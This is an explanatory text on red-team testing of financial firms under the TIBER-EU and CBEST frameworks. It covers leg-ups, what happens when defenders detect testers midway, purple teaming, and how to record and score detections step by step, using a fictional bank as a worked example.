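CBEST also helps testers when the intelligence provider finds a serious weakness before the attack. The firm may repair the weakness immediately, and the testers can then simulate it so that reporting it doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The Bank of England wants firms to tell the regulator about such repairs. A reader of the report should treat any later step that relied on the simulated weakness as conditional too, because a real intruder could no longer have used that weakness by then.

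### Information given at the start

The firm may also give the testers information before the attack, which is different from a leg-up. A test is "black box" if the testers begin with only what an outsider could find, and "grey box" if the firm also tells them about its employees, working routines or systems. In TIBER-EU, the firm decides how much to tell them. The information should be something an advanced attacker could have discovered with more time and without legal or ethical limits, and the testers mention it in the test plan. In CBEST, a grey-box approach to threat intelligence is standard.

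The same fact can be grey-box information in one test and a leg-up in another, depending on when the testers receive it. If they know the address of a payment server from the start, they never have to search for it, so the blue team has no chance to detect a search. If they receive the address after a week of failed attempts to find it, the blue team has had a chance to detect the search, and that week's logs contain evidence of it even if the team missed it.

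A leg-up is easier to allow for when reading the results than grey-box information, because it affects the attack only from the date it is given, while grey-box information affects the whole attack. With grey-box information, the reader has to ask at every step whether the testers would have been as quick and as quiet without it. The ECB says from experience that firms learn more from a test when they provide more relevant information. That is a good reason to share a lot, but the firm then learns less about whether it would notice someone gathering the same information.

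### A fictional test with 20 steps

In a fictional test, a bank's testers play a criminal group that wants to copy customer data. For simplicity, the example follows only one scenario. The plan has 20 steps: 6 to get in, 10 to move through the network to the data, and 4 to get out.

The testers carry out the first four entry steps, which should have given them a working login. But the bank requires a second proof of identity that they don't have, so they cannot begin the fifth step. When the deadline in the plan passes, the control team, with the test manager's approval, gives them a staff laptop with an ordinary employee's access. The laptop replaces the remaining two entry steps. The testers then carry out all the other steps as planned.

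| Phase | Planned steps | Steps carried out | Steps replaced by the laptop | Whose detection the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 6 | 4 | 2 | An outsider, in the first four steps |
| Through | 10 | 10 | 0 | An intruder who already has a staff laptop |
| Out | 4 | 4 | 0 | An intruder who already has a staff laptop |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 2 | |

The testers have therefore executed 18 steps, and any count of what the blue team detected should be out of 18. The other two steps never happened, so the bank should not count them as either detected or undetected. Counting them as undetected would make its defenders look worse than they were. Counting them as detected would also be wrong, because a login page can refuse an intruder without any analyst knowing.

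If the blue team had noticed nothing, the bank could say without reservation that an outsider's first four steps had gone unnoticed. It could also say that an intruder with a foothold, in this case a working staff laptop, had reached the customer data and left unnoticed. It could not say that an outsider had broken in, copied the data and escaped unnoticed, because nobody had done all of that.

The chance that an outsider completes the attack unnoticed is the chance of getting in unnoticed multiplied by the chance of remaining unnoticed afterwards. The 14 inner steps provide evidence only about the second. If the chance of getting in unnoticed were 5 per cent and the chance of remaining unnoticed were 80 per cent, the chance of completing the whole attack unnoticed would be 4 per cent. A report that gave only the 80 per cent figure would alarm the board by making the whole attack seem far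 more likely to go unnoticed than it is. One test can't establish either number, but the report can state which one the test concerns.

A leg-up matters less to the result when the blue team detects the testers. If the analysts caught the testers halfway through the network, a similar outsider without that help would either have failed at the login page or got past it and faced the same analysts. The bank could reasonably say that its defences as a whole would have stopped this intruder, as long as a real one would have behaved the same way inside the network.

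Supplying the laptop also left the analysts with less evidence. A real intruder who had completed the fifth and sixth steps might have left traces, such as a login from an unusual place. An analyst who saw something odd a week later could have connected the two. The testers' laptop came from the bank, so there was no sign of a break-in. "Given a foothold" therefore means given a foothold that the intruder obtained without leaving any evidence.

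### Do leg-ups spoil the realism?

Someone could object that everything after the fourth step is an attack the bank had already prevented, because a real criminal would have had no control team to let them in. The objection is especially strong if the testers gave up early. A tired team with a deadline might prefer being given a laptop to another two weeks of failed attempts, and the bank would then never find out whether its outer defences could have held.

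mnemonic's answer is that a test should teach the firm as much as possible, and need not prove that the testers are among the world's best at finding new software flaws. If they had spent all their time at the login page, the bank would have learned nothing about its inner defences. It might have a superb login page and nobody watching the customer database. Other intruders could also start from the inside: a dishonest employee already has a laptop, and a supplier may have access to the network. The Bank of England's interest in insider scenarios rests on the same idea.

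This answer is convincing about the inner defences. A test that ended at the fourth step would have produced no evidence about them, and people could easily have mistaken that lack of evidence for good news. But the objection is still correct about the claim that an outsider could get all the way, even if the leg-up was logged and there was a sensible reason for granting it.

The leg-up also makes it harder for the testers to state how sophisticated an attacker needed to be. In the fictional test, a beginner might have managed the 14 inner steps with the laptop, but getting past the login page might have taken a state-backed group. If the testers wrote that a beginner would have been enough, that would be true only of the steps inside the bank.

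If the control team helps the testers after only two days, the test loses evidence about the outer defences. Waiting until the tenth week forces the testers to rush through the bank's systems, which may make them easier to detect than the attacker they are imitating. A condition such as mnemonic's, which allows help after two weeks of unsuccessful attempts from outside, is a reasonable compromise if the testers agree on it before they know where they will get stuck.

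## What happens when the intruder is noticed midway

A red team test continues even if there is an alert in its fourth week. The testers still have at least eight weeks of attack left, with flags to reach and perhaps whole scenarios to run, and the bank wants to see how its defenders respond to what they have found.

Much depends on whether the blue team has detected only the attack or has also discovered that it is a test. An analyst who finds a strange program on a server and blames criminals has detected only the attack, so the test remains secret. If the analyst keeps digging, they may also realise that the program belongs to hired testers.

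### Letting the alarm travel upwards

The blue team will probably treat the testers as real attackers and escalate the incident to people who can order stronger measures. The ECB calls escalation a key part of the test, because the test is also meant to evaluate how the firm responds. The control team should therefore step in only if the escalation would have an unwanted effect on the business or bring in outsiders who should not be involved.

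The ECB gives three examples of uncontrolled escalation: the blue team shuts down critical servers to stop the attack, somebody reports the incident to the firm's supervisor, or somebody files a police report. The head of the control team should then pause the test and deal with the problem, while revealing as little as possible so that the test can continue.

Some of these actions would be compulsory in a real attack, so the control team may have to stop colleagues from following the rules. The ECB wants the team to plan for this, including for cases where staff contact the police, an outside incident response team or a platform where firms share warnings. A false warning could lead other banks to search for an attacker who does not exist.

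The control team can intervene discreetly because some of its members are at the top of the escalation chain. A senior manager who receives the incident report could offer to call the police personally and then not do so. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024), which covers the lighter British scheme, has the firm brief its control group on what to do if staff detect and escalate a test incident.

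Defenders can also cause damage. The European Commission requires the control team to assess the risk that the blue team's actions will interrupt critical activities or corrupt data. If an analyst disconnects a payment server to protect it from the testers, customers can't pay, just as if an attacker had disabled it. The outage might be justified to stop a criminal, but testers would never deliberately cause such harm.

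If the control team prevents a shutdown, nobody learns how quickly the blue team would have carried it out or whether it would have locked the testers out. The blue team's decision is still evidence, so the firm should record it, along with when the control team intervened. Otherwise a reader might conclude that the blue team saw the intruder and did nothing.

### Continuing in secret

If any employee or supplier detects the testers, the European Commission requires the control team to consult the testers and propose ways of continuing in secret, which the test manager must approve. The ECB's framework describes the same duty only for cases where somebody "irrevocably" detects the testers. Read literally, the Commission's legal requirement also covers an analyst who notices something, asks a colleague about it and soon forgets it.

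The simplest option is for the testers to carry on. If the blue team has locked one account, the testers may be able to continue without help by using another. The defenders know only what they would have learned from a real attack. They may be more watchful from then on, but a real intruder would face that too, so the later results remain good evidence.

If the defenders ask questions, the control team can give them a cover story. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests telling them that certain detections came from a local penetration test. This may satisfy the analysts, but it may also lead them to dismiss later alerts as part of the same test. The original detection still counts in the defenders' favour. But if they then ignore an alert that the story seemed to explain, the bank learns little about their skill, because someone inside the bank would rarely explain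 away a real intruder's activity. The bank should record the story, who heard it and which systems it covered.

Some analysts won't believe the cover story. The European Commission considers that a blue team member's discovery of the test can be a compelling reason to tell that person about it, so the firm may inform a single analyst if the test manager agrees. Anything this analyst detects afterwards is no longer detected by an unsuspecting defender. If the analyst also has to ignore the testers' activity, the team loses a defender, quite possibly its best one.

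The control team can also order a freeze, in which the testers stop until the defenders are less alert. The ECB warns that teams often pause and then make the mistake of reusing methods the defenders have already detected. After a freeze, the defenders may still be watching more closely than usual, or they may have decided that the intruder has gone.

A real intruder might also wait, so a freeze is fairly realistic. But a real intruder would have to guess when it was safe to return, while the control team can follow the incident reports and tell the testers when the defenders have closed the case. This helps the testers, so the firm would do well to log it alongside the leg-ups. Waiting also sets testers back more than it would a real intruder, since a two-week freeze would use up a sixth of a 12-week attack. The European Commission's standards include no rule on whether frozen days count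 towards the minimum length.

Testers can also switch methods, so the ECB wants them to have alternatives ready. Switching is easier early in the attack than in the final stage. If the testers have already broken into the bank's production systems and only need to copy or alter the data, the ECB thinks a sudden change could be counterproductive. The blue team's success against the first method is weak evidence of how it would have done against the second, so the bank should report the two separately.

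In one of two simultaneous tests that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described in August 2026, the organisation's defenders spotted the testers' first access and quarantined it, according to the trade publication GRC Report. CISA then switched to an "assumed breach", in which testers start inside the network as if they had already broken in. The defenders caught some of the later activity too.

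The defenders stopped the original attack, but *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers still took full control of the organisation's domain, the system that manages its accounts and permissions. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* concludes that fast containment can stop a break-in without closing the routes open to an intruder who gets inside some other way. A summary that mentioned only the takeover would omit the defenders' initial success.

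### Suspending the test

A freeze gives the defenders time to calm down, while a suspension is mainly for safety. The European Commission lets the head of the control team suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or critical functions at risk at the firm, its suppliers or other financial firms. The ECB's framework also mentions discovering a real break-in as a possible reason to suspend.

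The control team can suspend a test without revealing it to the blue team, but may have to reveal it because of whatever prompted the suspension. If criminals attack the bank during the test, the defenders need to concentrate on them, and the control team may have to disclose the test so that the defenders can tell the two intruders apart. The bank can also postpone the test. By the time it resumes, analysts may have left or the bank may have installed new detection software, so the record should include the dates of the suspension.

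CBEST control groups can also order a temporary halt at any time if they fear damage or disruption. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* asks for escalation procedures in advance and tells firms to consider extending the attack if the testers have not completed the scenarios. But the guide has no rules like the EU's for continuing a test after the defenders have been told about it. A British firm would presumably have to report the discovery to the regulator and then agree the next step case by case.

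### Limited purple teaming

In the EU, if a test can no longer be kept secret or run safely, it can switch to limited purple teaming, in which the testers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together. This is separate from the purple teaming exercise that every TIBER-EU test includes after the attack. The European Commission allows it only if the test cannot otherwise continue and the authority has approved it beforehand. The time spent on it counts towards the 12-week minimum.

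The ECB expects the control team to examine the alternatives first, including a simple pause. The control team then formally proposes an exercise with a specific scope and objectives. If the test manager agrees, the participants settle in advance how they will communicate, which information stays confidential, when the exercise starts and ends, and how they will report the results. The scenarios should stay close to the original ones. The outcome goes into the firm's repair plan, so the firm still needs to fix any weakness found at this stage.

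The ECB says this might be justified if, for example, the blue team has detected the testers and irreparably compromised the secrecy of the test. It might also be justified if the attack turns out to be riskier than expected, the defensive response is likely to disrupt the bank, or the escalation has already reached the police. The ECB also mentions cases where defenders suspect a test and might depart from their normal procedures.

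These examples go further than the European Commission's main rule, which refers to exceptional circumstances that threaten data, equipment or services. Discovery of a test spoils the evidence but does not necessarily endanger data. The preamble to the Commission's standards is broader, referring only to exceptional circumstances. The ECB adds that one of the main criteria should be that the event was outside the control of the control team, the testers and the test manager. An analyst discovering the test independently would meet that criterion, but a control team member revealing it would not.

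Counting the time when defenders are informed towards the 12 weeks is fair to a bank that detects the attack early, because making it start again would penalize it for having good analysts. But neither the Commission nor the ECB limits how much of the 12 weeks may take place with the defenders informed. The attestation gives only the total length of the attack, so its readers could not distinguish a test that stayed secret for 12 weeks from one that stayed secret for three.

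### Catch-and-release, war games and joint proofs of concept

Catch-and-release suits a late stage of the attack, when the blue team keeps detecting the testers and blocking their accounts and tools. The control team sets up a dedicated channel between the blue team and the testers. When the blue team detects something within agreed boundaries, such as a certain group of machines, it reports the evidence to the testers, who confirm or deny that they caused it. If they did, the blue team lifts the block, for example by reconnecting an isolated laptop, and the attack continues.

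The two sides can also agree to let the defenders carry out a response, such as shutting down a machine or starting a forensic investigation, so that the bank can see how well they do it. The defenders know that a test is under way on their systems, but may not know that it is a TIBER-EU test or which scenarios it includes. It is also useful if the testers say that the detected activity isn't theirs, because a real intruder may be in the network.

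The bank can still learn from the results whether its software raises alerts and whether its analysts can interpret them, but it learns less about whether the analysts would have acted on their own. Messaging the testers takes little effort, while waking the head of security at night for a false alarm is embarrassing, so defenders may report things that they would normally let pass. The firm could count the testers' denials as well as their confirmations, to distinguish a team that reports 40 suspicious events to find four real ones from a team that finds four by reporting five.

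In a war game, the defenders also know the flags. The testers try to capture them while the defenders try to protect them and remove the testers from the network. The ECB suggests this for unusual cases, such as when the blue team learns of the test very early. A bank can learn whether its defenders are able to stop an intruder when they know what the intruder wants, which real defenders seldom know, but it learns almost nothing about whether they would have noticed the intruder.

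The European Commission describes war games differently, as a way to test strategic decisions with more complex scenarios. That sounds more like an exercise for managers than a contest over flags. A reader who sees in a test summary that the bank held a war game would need to check what the participants did.

In a collaborative proof of concept, the testers and defenders gather evidence of whether a single weakness or attack step would work. It is used when the testers cannot safely try the step alone on live systems, or when the step is out of scope. They may discuss the expected result and the protections in place, and try parts of the step with dummy data or on a test system. Without touching a real payment, a bank could establish that an intruder with a certain account could change payment instructions. Because the defenders help carry out the step, the exercise provides no evidence that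 they would have spotted it.

### Splitting the record at the moment of disclosure

Neither the ECB nor the European Commission tells firms to divide the record of a test into the parts before and after the defenders learned of the test. The case for doing so is an inference from their guidance. The Commission's reason for secrecy is that informed staff would probably change the outcome. That is also a good reason to count detections by informed staff separately from those by unsuspecting staff.

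In the earlier example of a fictional bank, the testers carried out 18 steps, 4 from outside and 14 from inside with a laptop from the control team. This time, the blue team notices the seventh inside step and locks an account. The testers pause for ten days, then resume with another method. The blue team notices the second step after the pause, and an analyst traces it to the testing company. With the test manager's approval, the testers carry out the last five steps as catch-and-release, and the blue team reports four of them.

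| Part of the attack | What the defenders knew | Steps | Noticed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first detection | Nothing | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| After the freeze | An intruder had been in the network | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Catch-and-release | A test was under way | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All steps | – | 18 | 6 | 33% |

The blue team noticed a third of the steps overall but only 2 of 13, or 15 per cent, before the disclosure. A report that gave only the total would hide this difference. The bank should not attribute the whole difference to the disclosure, because only five steps came after it, and they include copying the data out, which may be easier to notice. The 9 per cent for the first part also needs care, because that part ends with a detection by definition. It would be clearer to say that the intruder completed ten steps before anyone noticed.

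The steps between the freeze and the announcement of the exercise still describe how the bank might fare against a real intruder, because a real attack would have put the defenders on guard in the same way. The last five steps do not, because the defenders had by then been told that the attack was an exercise. There is also a case for splitting the record earlier, at the first detection, since the defenders were on guard after it, and the bank can show that point, as the table does. A cover story falls in between, because the defenders are acting on false information from their own managers. The firm should mark the results that follow one, even if it counts them with the secret part.

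A split record still credits defenders for good work late in the test, under a heading that shows they knew about the test by then, though a bank might object that this gives them less credit. The split also keeps their best result from being overlooked. They made the detection that exposed the testers without knowing about the test, and in a single list it would be easy to miss among the four detections they made after they knew.

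A test in the United States offers a rough precedent. When CISA (2023) tested a large organisation, it had its testers first try to avoid detection and then, in a second phase, try to trigger a response. The phases differed in the testers' aim, and not necessarily in what the defenders knew. But detecting an intruder who wants attention is also a different achievement from detecting one who is hiding, and CISA kept the two phases separate.

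The record should separate detections made before the first defender learned of the test from those made after, and that moment may come before the test manager approves limited purple teaming. If an analyst identifies the testers on Monday and limited purple teaming begins on Thursday, any detections in between come from a team with an informed member. The EU's test summary must list the blue team's detections, any purple teaming during the attack, and the conditions for it. The European Commission does not explicitly ask when the defenders found out, so the firm should record that time on its own initiative.

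One date may not be enough for the whole test. The ECB allows limited purple teaming for one scenario while the others continue in secret, but the same analysts may be watching for all of them. Once they know that testers are in the payment system, they might search the rest of the network more thoroughly, or assume that an odd login elsewhere is part of the exercise. The records for the other scenarios then need to include the date the analysts learned about the first one, even if nobody has told them there are others.

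## Recording what was detected, step by step

When the active attack is over, the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. The bank then has two records of the same months: the testers' log of what they did, and the defenders' system logs, alerts and incident tickets, in which the testers' activity is mixed in with that of thousands of ordinary employees. Somebody has to combine them into a reconciled timeline, which lists each of the testers' actions alongside any matching logs, alerts and responses from the defenders.

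In TIBER-EU, the testers and the blue team use two reports and two joint exercises to record what was detected. In CBEST, the testers assess the defenders.

### The testers' report

The testers must give the control team their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The European Commission requires it to cover the flags they reached and missed, the attack paths and methods that worked or failed, any deviations from the plan, and the leg-ups they received. Failed attempts belong in the record because they can also leave traces, and a blue team that notices a failed attempt has caught the intruder before any harm was done.

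The testers must also list everything they know the blue team did to reconstruct or stop the attack. The testers see only some of these actions and can misread what they see. For example, they may think the blue team disabled an account when its password had expired. The blue team should therefore check the list.

The ECB asks for a description of stealth techniques, an opinion on the firm's detection, and a timeline with enough logs and detail for the blue team to write its own accurate report. The testers must support their account with evidence such as time-stamped logs and screenshots. They also assign each finding to one of five functions defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Outdated software on a server would be a finding about protection, while a lack of monitoring would fall under detection. Readers can then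 pick out the findings about detection without going through the whole list.

The testers' explanation of why the attack succeeded is provisional, because they know that nobody stopped them but seldom know why. There may have been no alert, or the alert may have gone to a mailbox that nobody reads.

### The defenders' report

The control team passes the testers' report to the blue team, which must deliver its own report within ten weeks of the end of the attack. If the testers use their full four weeks, the blue team has at most six. In practice it has less, because the joint exercises have the same deadline and the European Commission wants everyone to have both reports before the first exercise begins.

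At a minimum, the law requires the blue team to list, for each attack step in the testers' report, the attack actions it detected and the corresponding log entries. The blue team must also supply its evidence of the attack, its analysis of why the attack succeeded, its opinion of the testers' findings and the lessons it learned.

This wording requires log entries only where the blue team detected something. A bank could comply without saying whether each missed step was in its logs, although the repair depends on it. If a server keeps no record of logins, the bank has to start recording them, but if the record exists and no software checks it, the bank has to write a detection rule. The required analysis of causes may distinguish these two kinds of miss, but the law does not require the bank to do so for each step.

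The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) tells the blue team to compare the undetected attack steps with its own logs and explain why the existing controls did not work. It suggests searching all the log databases, one attack step at a time, for activity that was logged but not detected. The reasons it mentions for missed detection include that a system was not yet connected to the firm's monitoring and that nobody had defined the type of attack as something to watch for.

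For each step the defenders detected, the report should identify the tool that detected the testers and state whether it stopped them automatically. It should also describe what the staff did by hand and how they escalated the incident. The ECB wants clear evidence for all of this, such as an incident ticket's number and creation time.

The blue team also lists its threat hunts, which are searches for intruders made without waiting for an alert, and any changes to firewalls or detection rules during or after the attack. The dates of these changes matter when interpreting the results. If the analysts add a rule in the sixth week, a step in the seventh may raise an alert that the same step could not have raised in the fifth. A reader who did not know about the rule might conclude that the analysts had become more careful.

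The blue team also records where and when it found each file the testers left behind. It notes whether the testers had told it about the file, because finding a file after being told where it is is not evidence of detection.

The defenders may reject a finding if they justify the rejection and discuss it with the testers. They may also accept a finding but not the proposed repair, for example because the bank already knows of the problem from another test and is working on it.

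Logs may be deleted before the blue team can check them. An attack of 12 weeks lasts 84 days, and the testers may take another 28 to report, so the blue team may receive the list of steps 112 days after the attack began. If the bank deletes its logs after 90 days, those from the first 22 days will already be gone. The blue team should mark the steps from that period as "unknown", because "not logged" would wrongly suggest that the systems never recorded them. The control team knows the dates of the attack and could arrange for someone to keep copies of the logs, though the request might make the staff who run the logging system curious.

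### Planned steps and executed steps

The official texts differ on which steps the blue team should go through. In the European Commission's binding standards, they are the steps described in the report that the testers write after the attack. The ECB's guidance on the blue team report has the same wording. The ECB's framework refers to the steps in the test plan, which the testers write before the attack.

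This is probably a slip. The framework abbreviates the plan as RTTP and the report as RTTR, but elsewhere in the same chapter it uses RTTP for a document containing "findings and observations from the test", which a plan could not contain. In any case, the law prevails over the framework.

For a bank that followed the framework literally, the result would still depend on whether the blue team worked from the plan or from the testers' report. In the fictional test introduced earlier, the testers carried out 18 of the 20 planned steps, and the control team's laptop replaced the other two. A blue team working from the plan would have to enter something for those two steps, and it would have no row for anything the testers improvised. The testers' report would give it 18 rows, all for things that happened.

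### The replay and the purple teaming exercise

In the replay, the testers and the blue team go through the attack together, step by step, using the timeline from their reports. The ECB would like them to do this on live systems where possible, and the test manager attends if feasible. They also discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and how the bank could have stopped them.

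The two sides can correct the timeline during the replay. A tester may point out that the defenders have claimed credit for an alert from a machine the testers never touched, or the defenders may produce a ticket for a step the testers thought had gone unnoticed. The ECB describes the timeline as a "mutually agreed basis" for the joint exercises, but its guidance on the report does not say who decides if the two sides cannot agree. Testers who would like the bank to hire them again might concede a doubtful detection to avoid an argument. A bank that wants a reliable record could mark such entries as disputed.

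A purple teaming exercise follows, in which the two teams investigate questions the replay left open. It can be a tabletop discussion, perhaps with senior managers, about how the bank would restore its services after a ransomware attack. It can also be technical, with the teams trying a new variant of the attack on live systems or repeating part of the original one while the defenders watch what their systems record. The ECB thinks repetition can be especially helpful where the blue team struggled to detect the testers.

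Repeating a step can help show why the defenders missed it. If it leaves no trace the second time, the bank can be fairly confident that the system does not log that kind of activity. If a log entry appears, the defenders may have overlooked the original one, or someone may have changed the system's settings since. The defenders know what is coming and when during the repeat, so the step still counts as missed even if they notice it this time.

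The ECB prefers that testers clean up the bank's systems only after both exercises. Waiting makes it easier to retrace the attack, but it may leave the testers' tools on live systems for up to ten more weeks.

### Four detection outcomes

The ECB lists five kinds of attack activity that the teams might repeat in the purple teaming exercise:

- activity that did not appear in the defenders' logs;
- activity that appeared in the logs but that nobody detected;
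- activity that raised an alert which the defenders did not triage (assess and prioritise) properly;
- activity to which the defenders responded ineffectively;
- activity to which they responded by closing the attackers' route, without preventing the attackers from meeting their objectives.

The ECB's list is a set of suggestions for an exercise. Its items follow a warning through the organisation, from the first log entry to the response, so they can also serve as a scale for grading attack steps. The ECB does not use the list this way, and no authority requires firms to do so. The four detection outcomes below are an interpretation of the list.

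| Detection outcome | What happened | Where the main repair probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Not logged | No system recorded the step | Logging |
| Logged without an alert | A record existed, but nothing drew attention to it | Detection rules |
| Alerted but mishandled | An alert appeared, but the staff ignored, misjudged or wrongly closed it | Training, staffing or procedures |
| Acted on | The defenders responded to the step, whether or not the response worked | Speed and strength of the response |

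The last outcome combines the ECB's last two items and adds responses that stopped the attackers completely, which the ECB leaves out because it is choosing problems to work on. Combining them is reasonable if the question is whether anybody noticed the intruder, but the bank should record separately whether the response worked. A stricter reader could count an ineffective response as mishandled. Either choice is defensible if the bank makes the same one in its next test.

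Some events do not fit the scale neatly. A receptionist may report a stranger carrying a laptop, so the defenders act on a step that no computer logged. A firewall may block a connection and record this in a log that nobody reads, so nobody knows that an intruder is trying to get in. The blocked connection would be recorded as "logged without an alert", with a note that the firewall blocked it.

### The results of the fictional test

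The fictional bank can now complete its record. In this version, the test stays secret until the end, so every detection comes from defenders who don't know about it. The testers take the customer data in four steps, each of which happens to have a different outcome.

| Testers' log | Defenders' records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00: collect customer files in one place | No entry in any log | Not logged |
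| 11:30: prepare the files for sending | Entry in the server's log, no alert | Logged without an alert |
| 14:00: send a first batch out of the bank | Alert at 14:02; an analyst takes it for a backup and closes it at 14:20 | Alerted but mishandled |
| 16:00: send the rest | Alert at 16:03; another analyst blocks the connection at 17:15, after the last file has left | Acted on |

The second analyst recognised the theft too late to prevent it. The step counts as acted on, even though the testers reached their flag.

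The bank does the same for the other 14 steps and adds up the outcomes.

| Phase | Not logged | Logged without an alert | Alerted but mishandled | Acted on | Steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Through | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The bank's systems logged 11 of the 18 steps, or 61 per cent. Six steps, or 33 per cent, raised an alert, and the defenders acted on three, or 17 per cent. Any of these figures could appear in a report as the share of the attack that the bank "saw", so whoever writes the report has to specify which one they mean.

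The figures also show where warnings got lost. About 55 per cent of the logged steps raised an alert (6 of 11), and the defenders acted on half of the alerts (3 of 6). The bank can use these rates to estimate what each repair might achieve by itself:

- If the analysts handled every alert correctly, they would act on 6 of the 18 steps, or 33 per cent.
- If every logged step raised an alert and the analysts still acted on half of them, they would act on 5.5 steps on average, or 31 per cent.
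- If the systems logged every step and the other two rates stayed the same, the analysts would act on 4.9 steps, or 27 per cent.

The bank has the most unlogged steps, but more logging would help least unless it also improved what happens after a step is logged. These estimates are rough because the steps missing from the logs may be harder to recognise than the others, and more alerts would leave analysts less time for each one.

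The defenders acted on 2 of the 4 steps before the leg-up (50 per cent), but on only 1 of the 14 after it (7 per cent). The overall figure of 17 per cent therefore does not show how well they responded to either an outsider or an intruder who already has a staff laptop. The intruder with the laptop had completed 12 steps and begun the thirteenth, in which customer data was already leaving the bank, before any alert of the final phase appeared. Nobody responded until the fourteenth step.

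The bank may watch its entrances well and its interior badly, but the numbers are small. If the three detections had fallen at random among the 18 steps, at least two would have been among the first four about 11 per cent of the time. Steps inside the bank may also be harder to notice in any organisation. The contrast is still a good reason to examine the bank's internal monitoring, and the purple teaming exercise would be a suitable place to do it.

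A share of steps also gives every step the same weight. A blue team that expelled the testers at the first step and kept them out would have protected everything by acting on one step, while the fictional blue team acted on three and still lost the data. The report should so give the shares alongside the flags the testers reached and the time of the first response.

### What remains in the summary

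After the authority confirms that the testers' and defenders' reports contain the required information, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary. The European Commission's list of required contents includes "blue team detections, if any", but has no item for steps the blue team missed.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes the summary as an overview for senior management and the authorities, without detailed technical information about weaknesses. Under the guidance, the firm should add context by including the blue team's reflections on the test, any defensive action that affected the attack, and strong controls that the testers could not get past.

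The Commission's list does not say whether an alert that an analyst wrongly closed counts as a detection, so the fictional bank could truthfully write that its blue team had made either three detections or six. A reader could not learn from either number that the testers had carried out 18 steps, or that seven of them had left no trace in the logs. The summary must describe the attack paths and methods, so a patient reader could try to work out what the defenders had missed, but the firm does not have to divide the paths into steps.

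One extra sentence in the summary could preserve most of this information without naming any machine. It could say that, of 18 steps, the bank failed to log seven, logged five without an alert, mishandled alerts for three and acted on three, and that 14 of the 18 came after a leg-up. A cautious bank might object that criminals would like to know how much of an attack its systems fail to log, but the summary is already confidential and already describes successful attacks.

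The full reports contain the detail, but few people outside the firm read them. The test manager must at least be able to read them at the firm, and may ask for copies without sensitive information such as machine names. When authorities in other countries agree to share the results of a test they took no part in, the ECB has the firm send them the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. Those authorities may therefore learn which detections the blue team made but not how many steps it missed.

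### How the British schemes assess detection

CBEST relies on the testers' assessment, which uses a set of indicators as well as the interviews mentioned earlier, and does not ask the blue team for its own report. The Bank of England wants this assessment within two weeks of the attack ending, when memories are fresher than they may be in the tenth week of a TIBER-EU closure phase.

The procedure for assessing detection broadly follows the one for threat intelligence, in which the firm first scores itself on each indicator and collects evidence, and the outside company then reviews and challenges the scores. For detection, a certified manager from the testing company must vouch for the evidence and the final scores. The Bank says this is "not self-certification", and the firm cannot vet the results before the regulator receives them.

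In an older edition of the Bank of England's guide, with references from 2016, the CBEST team also used the same assessment document to assess the testers on the relevant indicators, and did not share the results with the tested firm. In the 2024 edition, the testing phase ends with an assessment of the firm alone. The older arrangement is a rare case of an authority grading the attackers in one of these tests, although it graded their professional standards, not how dangerous they were.

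The document containing CBEST's detection indicators does not appear to be public. The indicators for STAR-FS, the lighter British scheme, are public and may give some idea of what CBEST's testers look for. The only scored indicator in the Bank of England's STAR-FS guide concerns the security operations centre. A firm scores low if it has no such centre, medium if it has one that cannot fully analyse the system logs, and high if the centre monitors all activity and can analyse every alert and log. The score reflects the firm's resources, so a well-staffed centre that missed the whole attack could still score high.

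The other indicators are questions that call for evidence. They include those mentioned earlier about when the firm discovered each intrusion and whether the discovery was active (through security work), passive or externally informed. The testers also record when and how the firm contained each breach, meaning that it stopped the malicious activity. They also count the critical and non-critical systems they compromised.

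These questions cover some things the EU's required contents leave out. In the fictional test, the answers would show that the defenders' discovery of the data theft was active, and that the bank blocked the connection 75 minutes after the testers began sending the last files and 3 hours and 15 minutes after the first files had left. A bank could use these times to check whether it had become faster by its next test, even if the next testers divided their attack into different steps.

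The STAR-FS questions, however, are mostly about whole intrusions. They do not cover whether each missed step was in the logs, so the answers cannot separate the first two detection outcomes. The best record would add the British times and types of discovery to the ECB's step-by-step timeline. The EU rules allow a bank to do this, since the blue team may choose its own format.

The testers also give an overall opinion. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), their summary for senior readers includes a short comment on the firm's detection and response, and on whether these are above or below expectation for a firm of its type. This helps a board that cannot interpret a table of log entries. But the comment depends on what the testers have seen at other firms, so a testing company that has worked mainly with large banks may have a different idea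 of what to expect from a small insurer.

The British and EU procedures are prone to different errors. The tested firm pays CBEST's testers, but they still have less reason than the defenders to overstate how well the defenders did. However, they have to rely on evidence and interviews to find out what happened inside the security operations centre. A TIBER-EU blue team has direct access to its own logs and tickets, but it is reporting on its own performance.

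### Errors in matching the two accounts

The ECB also has a TIBER-EU blue team start its report only after receiving at least a draft of the testers' report. The defenders then know which machines and times to examine, so they can search the logs thoroughly. But an analyst who finds an odd login from March this way may sincerely remember wondering about it at the time, even if they didn't.

A step should count as detected only if there is evidence of the detection from before the defenders learned of the test. The control team could also save a copy of all open and closed incident tickets on the day it tells the defenders about the test. The ECB does not ask for this, but the copy would give the replay a fixed record of what the defenders knew before they saw the testers' report.

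Mismatched timestamps also cause errors. The testers may record times in one time zone and the bank's servers in another, and a test that runs from February to May crosses the change to summer time. Some systems record when a log entry reached a central database, which may be minutes after the event. If the testers take two steps within ten minutes, a small difference in recorded times can lead the teams to match an alert to the wrong step. The teams can correct for this by finding an event that both sides recorded, such as a successful login, and comparing the times. They should do this on more than one machine, since each clock may be off by a different amount.

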